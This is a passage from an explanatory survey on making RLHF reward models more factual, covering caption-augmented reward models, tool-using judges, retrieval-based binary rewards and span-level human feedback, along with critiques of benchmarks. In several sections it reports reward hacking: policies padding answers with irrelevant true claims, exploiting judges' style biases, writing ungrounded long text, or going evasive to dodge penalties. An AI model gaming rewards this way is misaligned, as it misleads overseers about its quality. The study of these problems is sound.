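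The augmented reward model also receives five captions, such as "a motorcycle parked at the side of a road", none of which mentions a rider. Responses that conflict with the captions tend to lose in the training data, so the reward model can learn to score them lower. It can find the conflict by comparing two pieces of text, which is easier for a language model than interpreting a photograph. If the correct response now leads by 1.5, the predicted chance that the rater prefers it rises to 82%. During reinforcement learning, the policy then loses reward when it invents a rider.

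The training loss is the usual one for reward models, and the human labels don't change. The reward model receives the captions both when it learns from the labels and when it scores the policy's new responses. It needs them at both stages because it has to learn how to use them and, once it depends on them, would do badly without them. The policy never receives the captions, so people who use the finished model don't have to supply any.

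For most images, the extra facts were five captions from COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. For multiple-choice questions from the A-OKVQA dataset, they were three short explanations of the correct answer, called rationales.

This method supplies information the reward model misses in the image, but it doesn't correct a rater who lacks the facts. In the Suez example, the rater chose the wrong date. A reward model given the correct date would still learn to predict the rater's choices, and if most raters made the same mistake, it would learn to score the wrong date higher. Captions work better because the raters can see the picture, so their labels already reflect what is in it. The captions then help the reward model learn why the raters preferred one response.

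### The other changes to the reward

Fact-RLHF also added two rules to the reward. For questions with a known answer, the first rule gave 2 points for a correct choice and none for a wrong one. Of the 72,000 prompts used for reinforcement learning, 22,000 were multiple-choice or yes/no questions of this kind. The other 50,000 were the opening questions of LLaVA conversations. The researchers left out the later questions because GPT-4's earlier answers in the same conversation might contain hallucinations.

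The second rule was a length penalty that depended on the type of question. For general questions, the penalty was 10 times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) divided by 896, the maximum length, so a 100-token answer lost about 1.1 points. For requests to describe an image in detail, the multiplier was 40, so a 200-token description lost 8.9 points. For questions that needed complex reasoning, longer answers got a small bonus instead. An answer that broke off before the end lost 8 points, whatever the type of question.

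The researchers then trained the policy for about 500 steps with a KL penalty ($\beta=0.1$). The table compares versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. MMHal-Bench, which the researchers designed, scores answers from 0 to 6 for hallucination and informativeness. LLaVA-Bench uses GPT-4 to rate general answer quality relative to GPT-4's own text-only answers. MMBench contains about 3,000 multiple-choice questions, and POPE contains questions about whether particular objects are in a picture.

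| Training | Reward model | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | MMBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | none | 1.8 | 86.3 | 52.1 | 82.7 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 7 billion | 1.8 | 87.8 | 50.8 | 82.7 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 13 billion | 1.8 | 93.4 | 48.9 | 82.7 |
| Fact-RLHF | 13 billion | 2.1 | 94.1 | 51.4 | 81.5 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because the models are the same size. Fact-RLHF raised the MMHal-Bench score by 0.3 and the LLaVA-Bench score by 0.7. Using a larger reward model without captions raised the LLaVA-Bench score much more, by 5.6 points. Fact-RLHF also gained 2.5 points on MMBench, recovering most, but not all, of what ordinary RLHF had lost relative to the fine-tuned model.

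The POPE score in the table, which is F1, fell by 1.2 points, perhaps more because the model became cautious than because its vision got worse. Averaged over POPE's three sets of questions, the final model's accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 83.1% for the fine-tuned model, but it answered "yes" to only 41.8% of questions, down from 47.1%. F1 falls when a model misses objects that are present. *RePOPE* (2025) also found annotation errors in the COCO images behind POPE, and correcting them changed model rankings notably.

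More seriously, no experiment in the paper tests the captions separately from the two added rules. Rewarding correct choices could explain the gain on MMBench, which is a multiple-choice test. The length penalty could explain some of the gain on MMHal-Bench, since the researchers blame ordinary RLHF's weak result there on longer answers. On LLaVA-Bench, the final model improved on the fine-tuned one by 14.5 points for complex reasoning, where the reward included a bonus for length, but by less than 5 for conversation and detailed description.

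A length rule alone can change results considerably. *BalCapRL* (2026) trained a captioning model with and without a penalty for captions much shorter or longer than a reference. Without the penalty, the model wrote shorter captions than it had before training, possibly to avoid mistakes, and its score on one measure of caption quality fell. Adding the penalty greatly improved that score.

Sun and colleagues also tried using the augmented reward model to remove poor examples from LLaVA's original training data. Discarding 30% to 70% of the data raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 81.0 to at most 81.8 and left scores on the other three benchmarks largely unchanged. Sun and colleagues suggest that the reward model may not have been good enough to filter the data, and that filtering doesn't give a model negative feedback about its own hallucinations.

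### What 96 questions can show

MMHal-Bench has one question for each combination of eight question types and twelve subjects, such as animals or furniture. The types include counting, comparing objects, describing a whole scene, and answering questions about something that isn't in the image. The researchers chose questions that made the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinate, so the benchmark is hard for models like it. Its images come from a different collection to avoid pictures the models had already trained on.

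GPT-4 grades the answers. The version available to the researchers accepted only text, so they gave it a list of objects in the image and a human-written answer. It rates answers with a hallucination from 0 to 2 and answers without one from 3 to 6, with more informative answers scoring higher in each range. For two of the models, GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination.

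The detailed results undercut the claim that LLaVA-RLHF hallucinates less. The 7-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate was 67% after fine-tuning and 68% after Fact-RLHF, a difference of one question. The 13-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 55% to 57%. The average ratings still went up, from 1.76 to 2.05 for the smaller model and from 2.43 to 2.53 for the larger one, so the answers apparently became more informative. The added facts might have prevented an increase in hallucination that ordinary RLHF would have caused, but the paper doesn't give a rate for ordinary RLHF.

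Such small differences could also be due to chance. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 2, the average over 96 questions has a standard error of about 0.2, so a gap of 0.3 between two models is weak evidence of a real difference. A hallucination rate of 67% has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, tested the benchmark itself, with GPT-4o as the grader. They ran it twice on 20 versions of open models, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88, the lowest of the seven benchmarks they compared. Only 79% of the items they sampled had a clear question, a correct answer and the right type label. The scores correlated at 0.75 with human judgments of hallucination.

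The scoring also rewards evasion. A model that answered "I can't tell" to every question should score 3, above the 2.53 of the best model in the paper. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well and recommend using LLaVA-Bench alongside MMHal-Bench. Having people check the answers, as RLHF-V later did for LLaVA-RLHF, avoids the problems with an automatic grader. Researchers still use MMHal-Bench, though, for example in *Attention Reallocation* (2025).

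### When captions are wrong or incomplete

A caption usually mentions the main things in a picture and leaves out most of the rest. If the motorcycle response adds that a red helmet hangs from the handlebar, the five captions probably won't show whether that is true. If the reward model treats every unmentioned detail as false, the policy will learn to leave out true details, but if it ignores unmentioned details, the policy will be free to invent them.

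*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by using the reference caption to find possible errors and the image to check them. Its reward model is a vision-language model, used without further training, that receives the image, the reference caption and the policy's caption. It looks for facts that the policy left out and statements that contradict the reference, then counts only the problems that the image confirms, so the policy should not lose points when it is right and the reference is wrong. The reward is a weighted combination of the model's 0-to-10 scores for correctness, completeness and text quality.

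The researchers also work out what an incomplete reference would do. Suppose a picture contains $N$ facts, the reference covers $m$ of them, and the policy gets $k$ facts wrong. An error can be caught only if it concerns a fact that the reference covers. If both the covered facts and the errors are random selections, the chance that every error escapes is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{N-m-j}{N-j}$$

If a response states 50 facts and gets three wrong, a reference that covers 10 of the facts misses all three errors 50% of the time, and one that covers 20 misses them all 21% of the time. A shorter reference therefore gives a weaker signal. Each additional error still lowers the expected reward, however short the reference is, so the policy does best by stating every fact correctly.

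This conclusion depends on the reference covering a random selection of facts, but captions tend to mention the same prominent objects. If no reference covers the background, the policy can invent background details without losing reward, and more training won't fix this.

*Vero* (2026) takes a riskier approach. Its judge doesn't receive the image and is instructed to treat the reference answer as the truth about anything visual. If the reference is wrong, the judge can't detect the error and will mark down a correct answer. Yan and colleagues found that over 10% of the items they checked in two benchmarks built on COCO's human annotations were invalid, mainly because of errors in the original data. Those annotations list objects, so the error rate for COCO's captions could be different.

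### Removing the caption or the image

Unlike the Fact-RLHF paper, *VCap* isolates the effect of the caption. Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter captioning model with the full reward, then repeated the training with either the reference caption or the image removed from the reward model's input. The table gives average scores on two captioning benchmarks and the factuality score from the first.

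| Reward model's input besides the policy's caption | CapMAS average | CapMAS factuality | DecapBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 76.3 | 69.2 |
| Image and reference caption | 81.5 | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| Reference caption only | 81.0 | 81.4 | 71.7 |
| Image only | 77.7 | 76.3 | 69.5 |

With only the image, nearly all of the improvement disappeared, and factuality was no better than before training. With only the reference caption, most of the improvement on CapMAS remained, as did 60% of it on DecapBench. This is much stronger evidence for factual augmentation than the 2023 ablation, because the other parts of the reward stayed the same. The benefit may be smaller for other tasks, because a reference caption is close to an answer key for captioning but may not contain the answer to a particular question about the picture.

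A model wrote the reference captions in these experiments, so the method doesn't need human-annotated images. Lu and colleagues then used the trained model to write new references and repeated the training from the original starting point. The CapMAS average rose from 81.5 to 83.5. Most of the other scores also improved, but precision on DecapBench fell from 87.8 to 86.4.

People also checked captions of 500 images and confirmed 494 false statements in the trained model's captions, compared with 442 to 996 for four larger models. The trained model's captions averaged about 1,500 words, at least three times as long as the others, so it made far fewer errors per word. But people checked only the problems that an automatic judge had found by comparing captions, so they could have missed false details that no other caption mentioned. The reward agreed with the human ranking for 61.1% of caption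 pairs, even with ties counted as agreement.

*CapRL++* (2026) also found that a 3-billion-parameter model's captions got worse during training when the reward came from a vision-language judge without reference facts. The paper describes how a policy can exploit such judges by writing long passages with little basis in the image, a problem much like the one Sun and colleagues had in 2023. *CapRL++* instead scores captions by how useful they are for a task with more objective results, which brought the small model roughly level with a 72-billion-parameter one.

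### Using captions to check the labels

Captions can also help developers decide which preference labels to trust before training. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *From Captions to Rewards (CAREVL)*, had GPT-4o compare pairs of responses to questions about images. They then gave five text-only reward models the two responses and a machine-written caption of the image. If at least four of the five agreed with GPT-4o, the researchers treated the label as reliable. They used the reliable labels for a first round of training and re-examined the others for a second round, which used DPO.

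Unlike Fact-RLHF, this remedy uses the facts to influence which labels the model learns from, so it also works with methods like DPO that have no separate reward model. The finished model, which judges responses to image questions, was right on 67.8% of pairs in a standard test, compared with 28.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model it started from.

The caption-based check accounts for only part of this gain. Dai and colleagues removed parts of their method one after another, and removing the last part, the text-only reward models, lowered accuracy from 54.3% to 49.8%. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points on general questions and 3.3 on hallucination but rose slightly on reasoning. The researchers suggest that a short caption rarely contains enough information to check an argument about an image, so few reasoning pairs passed the filter.

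### Looking up the facts when they are needed

A fixed caption can't cover every claim a response might make. In *ARM-Thinker*, Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that can gather evidence for itself. It can crop and enlarge part of an image, retrieve pages from a long document, or run any of 19 checks on whether a response follows instructions such as word limits. In one of their examples, two responses give different zip codes for the address on a complaint form. The reward model searches the document, finds the address on page 5, and picks the response that matches it, whereas its base model picked the other one.

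Reinforcement learning taught the reward model when to use the tools. At first it earned points for trying them, and later mainly for reaching the right judgment, with a bonus if a tool call also succeeded. The researchers compared the trained model with the original 7-billion-parameter model on a new test of how well models judge responses.

| Reward model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
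| Original model | 46.1 | 44.3 |
| ARM-Thinker | 59.2 | 64.6 |

Tools made the original model slightly worse, so access to evidence doesn't help a reward model that hasn't learned to use it. Training ARM-Thinker added 13.1 points without tools, and tools added another 5.4. The trained model was still right only 52.4% of the time on long documents. Ding and colleagues tested ARM-Thinker as a judge, so their results don't establish whether a policy trained on its scores would hallucinate less.

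Other systems use specialized programs to check what is in the image. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) trains a reward model to detect hallucinated objects, partly on 9,400 of the LLaVA-RLHF comparisons. It also uses an object detector to measure how many of the objects in the picture a response mentions, which discourages the model from avoiding errors by saying very little. The two scores guide the model as it writes, without retraining it. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) has a model choose the checks for each question. The model's instructions call for a check against the image in almost every case and a comparison with the correct answer whenever one is available.

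## Checking written answers against sources

The photographs in the COCO collection already had captions, but a written answer about the Suez Canal comes with no source to check it against, so a person or a program has to find the evidence first. The evidence can then go to the rater who labels the pair, to an automated judge, or into a rule that sets the reward directly. Evidence shown to the rater can change the label itself, since a rater who reads that the canal opened in 1869 can choose the other answer. The captions in Fact-RLHF could not correct a wrong human label.

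### Showing the evidence to raters

Early systems had the model supply its own evidence. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) searched the web and collected passages to support its answers, and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) attached word-for-word quotations. Raters could then compare an answer with its sources instead of relying on memory. But the model can pick a misleading quotation, and the rater doesn't see the evidence the model left out.

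A separate fact-checker avoids this problem but can be wrong itself. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe one they built, which splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence by the share of runs that agreed with it. On 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, the checker matched careful reference labels 87.7% of the time. Individual crowdworkers matched them 75.1% of the time, and the crowdworkers' majority vote matched them 80.6% of the time.

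The checker was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the crowdworkers' majority vote. Having people judge only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain may be a little smaller on new ones.

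They then tested whether the checker could help people with the sentences that were hard for it. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of its output, and a tenth group, which saw none, was right 69.3% of the time. Search results with selected quotations raised accuracy to 73.3%. None of the other eight kinds of help improved it significantly.

The main reason was that raters followed the checker's advice when it was wrong. When they saw its reasoning and verdict as well as the quotations, they were right on 86% of the sentences that the checker had judged correctly, up from 71.3% without help. But where the checker was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, despite several warnings that it could be. The checker was right on only about three-fifths of the sentences they rated, so a drop of about 22 points on the rest would cancel the 15-point gain. With quotations alone,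 accuracy rose to 79.3% where the checker was right and didn't fall where it was wrong. Showing raters two opposing arguments made no clear difference.

Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when raters who saw quotations decided the hard sentences by majority vote. Practice may explain part of this result, because the comparison group had worked earlier, and unaided raters from the same pool improved from 75.1% to 82.7% over the study. By the last round, quotations no longer helped raters, and also showing them the checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

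Jain and colleagues also describe mixed results for CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. None of these results directly measures the effect on RLHF. The DeepMind raters judged whether single sentences were accurate, not which of two answers was better, and nobody trained a model on their labels.

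### Judges that search and run code

An automated judge can look up information before it scores an answer. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) presents an early reward model of this kind, called Themis. Themis first reasons in writing about whether it needs a tool, then calls one, reads the result, and repeats these steps if necessary. It then writes a short rationale and outputs a score. Training combines the usual Bradley–Terry loss with a loss that teaches the model to write the tool calls and the reasoning.

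The researchers tested Themis on pairs of one good answer and one plausible but bad answer written by GPT-4. The table compares Themis with an ordinary reward model built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, using the percentage of pairs in which each gave the good answer a higher score.

| Tool the question calls for | Ordinary reward model | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 33.7 | 90.9 |
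| Calendar | 84.0 | 100.0 |
| Weather records | 83.5 | 100.0 |
| Code interpreter | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| Calculator | 94.2 | 98.1 |
| Wikipedia | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Google Search | 72.4 | 64.9 |

Tools that return a definite result helped most. Looking up general facts hardly helped, and on the web-search questions Themis did worse than the ordinary reward model. It did better when the researchers trained it on those questions alone (76.1%, compared with 65.1%). They attribute the worse result to the varied sources of the search data, especially Reddit. When they changed a weather report from sunny to raining, Themis's preferences mostly changed to match, so a wrong search result would presumably lead it to prefer the wrong answer.

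In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues at Apple (2025) added tools to ordinary language models instead of training a special one. Their system first selects the tools that suit the two answers. It can check facts by web search, run code, or check calculations. A language model then uses the results to choose between the answers. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary AI judge.

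To test fact-checking, the researchers took pairs of similar long answers and planted one to three errors in one of them, such as a wrong date. For programming, they paired working solutions to competition problems with failed attempts by GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of pairs that GPT-4o judged correctly with a simple prompt ("which is better?") or a detailed one that included an instruction for it to write its own answer first.

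| Task | Prompt | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Simple | 63 | 81 |
| Long factual answers | Detailed | 78 | 80 |
| Competition programming | Detailed | 38 | 72 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Simple | 75 | 93 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Detailed | 88 | 93 |

For factual answers, the better prompt gave most of the benefit of web search at much lower cost. Human annotators chose the right answer 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie. Running code helped far more on hard programming problems, where judges without tools did worse than guessing. Those judges may have preferred the style of GPT-4, which had written all of the wrong solutions.

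Tools didn't help on every task. On school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the detailed prompt without tools beat every version with them. On simple coding tasks, where judges were already right over 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. Giving GPT-4o search and a code interpreter without the surrounding system brought no notable gain on any task. Findeis and colleagues also ran Themis on four of their datasets, where it did no better than chance, though they suspect their own setup may partly explain this result.

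Training a judge to search seems to work better than just giving it a search engine, much as it did for judging images. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge by rewarding it for choosing the right answer, and added a bonus for suitable tool calls only when the choice was right. They created 27,000 training pairs by having a model answer each question twice, once with a relevant document and once without, and counted the answer written with the document as better. On new pairs made in the same way, the trained judge was right 91.3% of the time. GPT-4o was right 54.1% of the time without tools and 62.8% with them.

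The 91.3% partly reflects how the researchers made the pairs. Without checking any facts, a judge can learn to recognize an answer written from a document. Another judge that trained on the same pairs but couldn't search still improved from 54.2% to 68.0%. On two established tests with other kinds of pairs, OpenReward averaged 78.5%, compared with 78.1% for a judge without tools. Tool use has spread since then. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 34 judges that use tools, including code execution, web search and search of stored documents.

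### Turning fact-checks into preference pairs

A program that can check facts can also produce preference labels. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a model write ten short biographies of each of 296 people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into single claims, and a smaller model checked every claim against the person's Wikipedia article. A biography's score was the share of its claims that passed. In each pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the higher score became the preferred response, and the researchers trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Ten biographies per person make 45 pairs, so the method produced up to 13,320 pairs without any human rater. The researchers cite an estimate that professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes to check one biography.

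A second version of the method needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, the model answers it 20 times, and the share of the most common answer becomes the claim's score. If 15 of the 20 answers give 1869 as the year the Suez Canal opened, the score is 0.75. As the paper describes it, a claim that the canal opened in 1859 would also score 0.75, because the method doesn't compare the claim with the most common answer. The score therefore measures how sure the model is about the question, not whether the claim is true.

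The trained 7-billion-parameter model had a 58% lower error rate than Llama-2-chat, which had been through ordinary RLHF, when writing biographies, and a 40% lower rate when answering medical questions. Only the version that used Wikipedia both increased the number of correct statements and reduced the number of incorrect ones. The researchers measured errors with the same kind of Wikipedia check that had produced the labels, so the test would have missed any mistakes the checker makes consistently.

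Hurried raters favor a confident tone over the truth. Labels made by checking answers against sources avoid this bias unless the checker has it too, but they measure only accuracy. They also come from answers the model wrote before training, and its errors may change as it learns.

### A reward for answers without contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, check each new answer during training instead. Their method, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward or Binary RAR, works as follows:

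1. Before training, GPT-4.1 selects prompts from real chatbot conversations whose replies contained checkable facts. The researchers search Google using the original reply, store up to ten web pages per prompt, and drop prompts with fewer than three.
2. During training, the policy writes several answers to a prompt.
3. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages.
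4. A 32-billion-parameter model reads the whole answer and the passages, and looks for contradictions. The reward is 0 if it finds any and 1 if it finds none.
5. A reinforcement learning method called GRPO compares the answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation.

If two answers out of eight have no contradictions, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. After normalization, those two answers each get a reward of +1.73 and the other six each get −0.58, so training makes the two more likely. If all eight answers contain contradictions, or none do, that prompt provides no training signal.

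An answer with an invented detail still earns a reward of 1 if the stored pages don't mention that detail. This rule is weaker than the one described in the abstract, which gives 1 only to an entirely correct answer.

With only two possible rewards, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the probability of every clean answer by the same factor, so their proportions don't change:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\qquad\text{if } r(x,y_1)=r(x,y_2)=1$$

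If the original model was twice as likely to give one clean answer as another, the trained model should be too. The 2026 conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives this as the reason the method preserves a model's other abilities. A graded reward, by contrast, also shifts probability among the clean answers, towards those that score higher.

The main comparison is with VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and gives a graded score based on how many are supported by search results. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Long-form hallucination is the percentage of claims that are wrong, and short-form hallucination is the percentage of questions answered wrongly. AlpacaEval measures general answer quality, and the last column averages ten tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval.

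| Training | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval | Ten-test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by factual score | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| General quality judge | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

In long answers, Binary RAR was only about 3 points better than the graded reward, though the gap was 9 points for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its advantages were larger in short answers and general quality. The quality comparison may be slightly uneven, because the researchers report stopping training once any ability test fell by more than 10%, but AlpacaEval fell by 23% with VeriScore.

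Unlike VeriScore, Binary RAR gives an all-or-nothing reward, looks for contradictions instead of support, and judges the answer as a whole. Chen and colleagues tested rewards with only some of these changes. Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward still lowered answer quality. Rewarding the share of claims without contradictions led the model to write accurate but less relevant statements. Having the same checker give a score from 0 to 10 led the model to exploit the checker's bias toward certain styles. The benefit therefore seems to come from combining an all-or-nothing reward with a check of the whole answer.

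### Learning to say less

A model can avoid contradictions by making fewer claims. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An answer with 5 claims is then error-free 59% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 12%. If the original model writes both lengths equally often, about 83% of its error-free answers are short, so a policy that gives only error-free answers will mostly write short ones. Chen and colleagues observed this problem when the KL penalty was weak. In one experiment with $\beta$ at 0.001, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers, and tripling $\beta$ prevented this.

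In the researchers' main experiment, the model mostly dropped wrong claims. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model also declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test of fairly obscure facts. Wrong answers fell from 71% of questions to 27%, and correct ones from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy was the same as before training, so training hadn't erased the facts.

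Still, answering never earns a higher expected reward than declining. "I don't know" always earns 1, while an answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.9 on average. Only the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a model that usually answers, stops the policy from always declining.

Other rewards give the model some reason to answer. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods, including KnowRL, which gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns $3p-1$ on average, so on these points alone it should answer only when $p$ is above two-thirds. When the team skipped KnowRL's initial supervised training, the model ended up refusing everything.

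Refusing to answer is especially wasteful when the answer would be long, because long answers usually mix things the model knows with things it doesn't. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims. Training Qwen3-8B to abstain lowered its average score from 65.6 to 30.2. The paper's method uses web searches to label each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and has GPT-5 rewrite the answer to leave out or tone down the unreliable parts. Training on these examples raised the score to 69.1.

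### True statements that don't help

Graded rewards have the opposite weakness, because padding can raise them. FactGRPO, another of the five methods, includes the term $S/(1+T)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.73. Adding ten supported claims that the question didn't ask for raises this to 18/21, or 0.86, without correcting either unsupported claim. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, reports the same problem with a penalty based on the share of false claims.

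Amatya and colleagues found at least one true but irrelevant claim in 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies. They treat this as reward hacking, but the share was 36% to 46% for every method that wrote long answers, so FactGRPO's reward may not be the cause. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered the measured accuracy of long answers by 4 to 15 points, so adding such claims also raises evaluation scores.

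Padding a wrong answer doesn't raise its reward under Binary RAR, because one contradiction still gives 0. But an answer that fails to address the question gets 1 if nothing contradicts it. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) addresses missing content by listing the information that a full answer to each question should contain, and basing the reward on that list.

A list like this needs a good judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges on medical and scientific questions. The first, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models 76–82% of the time. With this judge, the reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores improved much less and then leveled off. With the second judge, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the reward and the panel's scores rose together.

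### When the evidence is missing or wrong

A search may find no support for a true claim, and VeriScore counts an unsupported claim against the answer. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims. Where the two labelers agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on support therefore penalizes many claims that the evidence backs up. Binary RAR avoids most of this harm by looking only for contradictions, but the policy can then invent details about obscure people and events without being penalized.

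The choice of sources also affects the results. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, measured accuracy fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. In Binary RAR, the stored pages come from a search based on the original chatbot's reply. They probably cover that reply's claims better than new claims the policy makes, and if the reply repeated a popular myth, the pages may repeat it too. *FARCA* (2026) tries to limit the effect of unreliable fact-checks by estimating how reliable each one is before using it in the reward.

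### Whether the gains hold up

Luo and colleagues trained five models with their own methods. For comparison, they also trained four of these models with Binary RAR and VeriScore rewards. The table shows their combined score, averaged over five sets of prompts.

| Model | Original | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
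| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Binary RAR hardly changed the two smaller Qwen models, which it had improved a lot in the original experiments. The training prompts and the evidence used for scoring may have differed enough to matter, and researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. The different score doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the combined score would also have risen if the models had kept their correct claims and dropped half of the wrong ones.

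Amatya and colleagues reproduced five methods, including FLAME, which is closely derived from the preference pairs built by Tian and colleagues. They did not reproduce Binary RAR. FLAME again improved accuracy in its original setting, but the reproduction did not support the claim that it preserves helpfulness. Its win rate against ordinary training was 37.7%, compared with the published 51.2%. When the researchers trained the same Llama model with each of the five methods, none substantially improved on the untrained version. They trained only small add-on layers, ran each method once, and used a tenth of the published amount of training for FactGRPO, so these results don't rule out larger gains with more training.

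### Questions without a factual answer

Fact-checking can't show which of two poems about a goldfish is better. Under Binary RAR, both would get a reward of 1, and the policy would learn nothing from the comparison. Most of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues studied came from taste and unclear prompts, so they would remain even if every rater had perfect evidence.

Developers therefore have to decide when to check facts. Binary RAR trains only on prompts with checkable answers, while FLAME also uses other prompts and ranks responses to them by how well they follow instructions. Apple's tool-using judge used an ordinary judge for 74% of general chat and safety pairs, and its accuracy on them dropped by no more than about 2 points. Some of its mistakes came from checking facts when it shouldn't have. For example, it sometimes chose the more accurate answer to a dangerous request over a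 refusal.

Training a model to write answers that are both accurate and well written requires more than one signal. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, training on general quality alone raised long-form hallucination from 61.9% to 65.4%. *Baichuan-M3* combines accuracy and quality signals by adjusting the penalty for false claims according to how well the answer performs the medical task.

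## Marking which passage is wrong, and in what way

When people compare two long answers, they usually notice particular faults, such as a wrong date, a repeated point or something left out, but a preference label records none of these. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had raters mark the faults themselves and trained a separate reward model on each kind, a method they called Fine-Grained RLHF. In the Suez example, a mark on "1859" would tie the low score to the date, and nothing in the mark would lead the reward model to penalize the paragraph's length or tone. The rater still has to know the date or look it up, and the raters in the 2023 study had source passages to check against.

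### What the raters marked

The dataset, QA-Feedback, contains questions that can be read in more than one way, each with Wikipedia passages that help to answer it. The policy was T5-large, a model with about 770 million parameters, which the researchers first trained on 1,000 human-written answers. It then answered the remaining questions, and raters marked three kinds of error:

- Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. Two raters seldom marked exactly the same words, so the researchers turned these marks into labels on sub-sentences, the stretches between commas or semicolons.
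- Statements that the passages contradict or don't support. These became labels on whole sentences. Raters didn't check a stretch for factual errors if they had already marked it as irrelevant.
- Missing information, which applies to the answer as a whole.

Wu and colleagues chose 15 workers after reviewing about 70 attempts at a qualification test. The workers marked errors in answers and, for comparison, also gave ordinary preferences. Each task took about six minutes and cost about $1.65 per question. In that time, a worker could mark the errors in one answer or compare four answers in all six possible pairs. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes.

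Two workers independently marked the same 300 examples. They agreed on 83% of sub-sentences for relevance, 92% of sentences for factual errors, and 85% of answers for missing information. As with the omissions in *PrivacyAlign*, raw agreement overstates reliability for errors that people seldom mark, so the table also includes chance agreement and kappa, both estimated from the share of items marked in the training data.

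| Error | Agreement | Share marked | Agreement by chance | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | 83% | 48% | 50% | 0.66 |
| False or unverifiable | 92% | at most 32% | at least 57% | at most 0.82 |
| Missing information | 85% | 75% | 63% | 0.60 |

The 32% is an upper limit because the training data for factual errors left out sentences whose only fault was irrelevance. If raters marked 15% of all sentences as false, chance agreement would be 75% and kappa would be 0.69, barely higher than the kappa for relevance. All three estimates are higher than the kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 that Zhang and colleagues found for overall preferences in other datasets, although the tasks differ a lot.

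### Three scores instead of one

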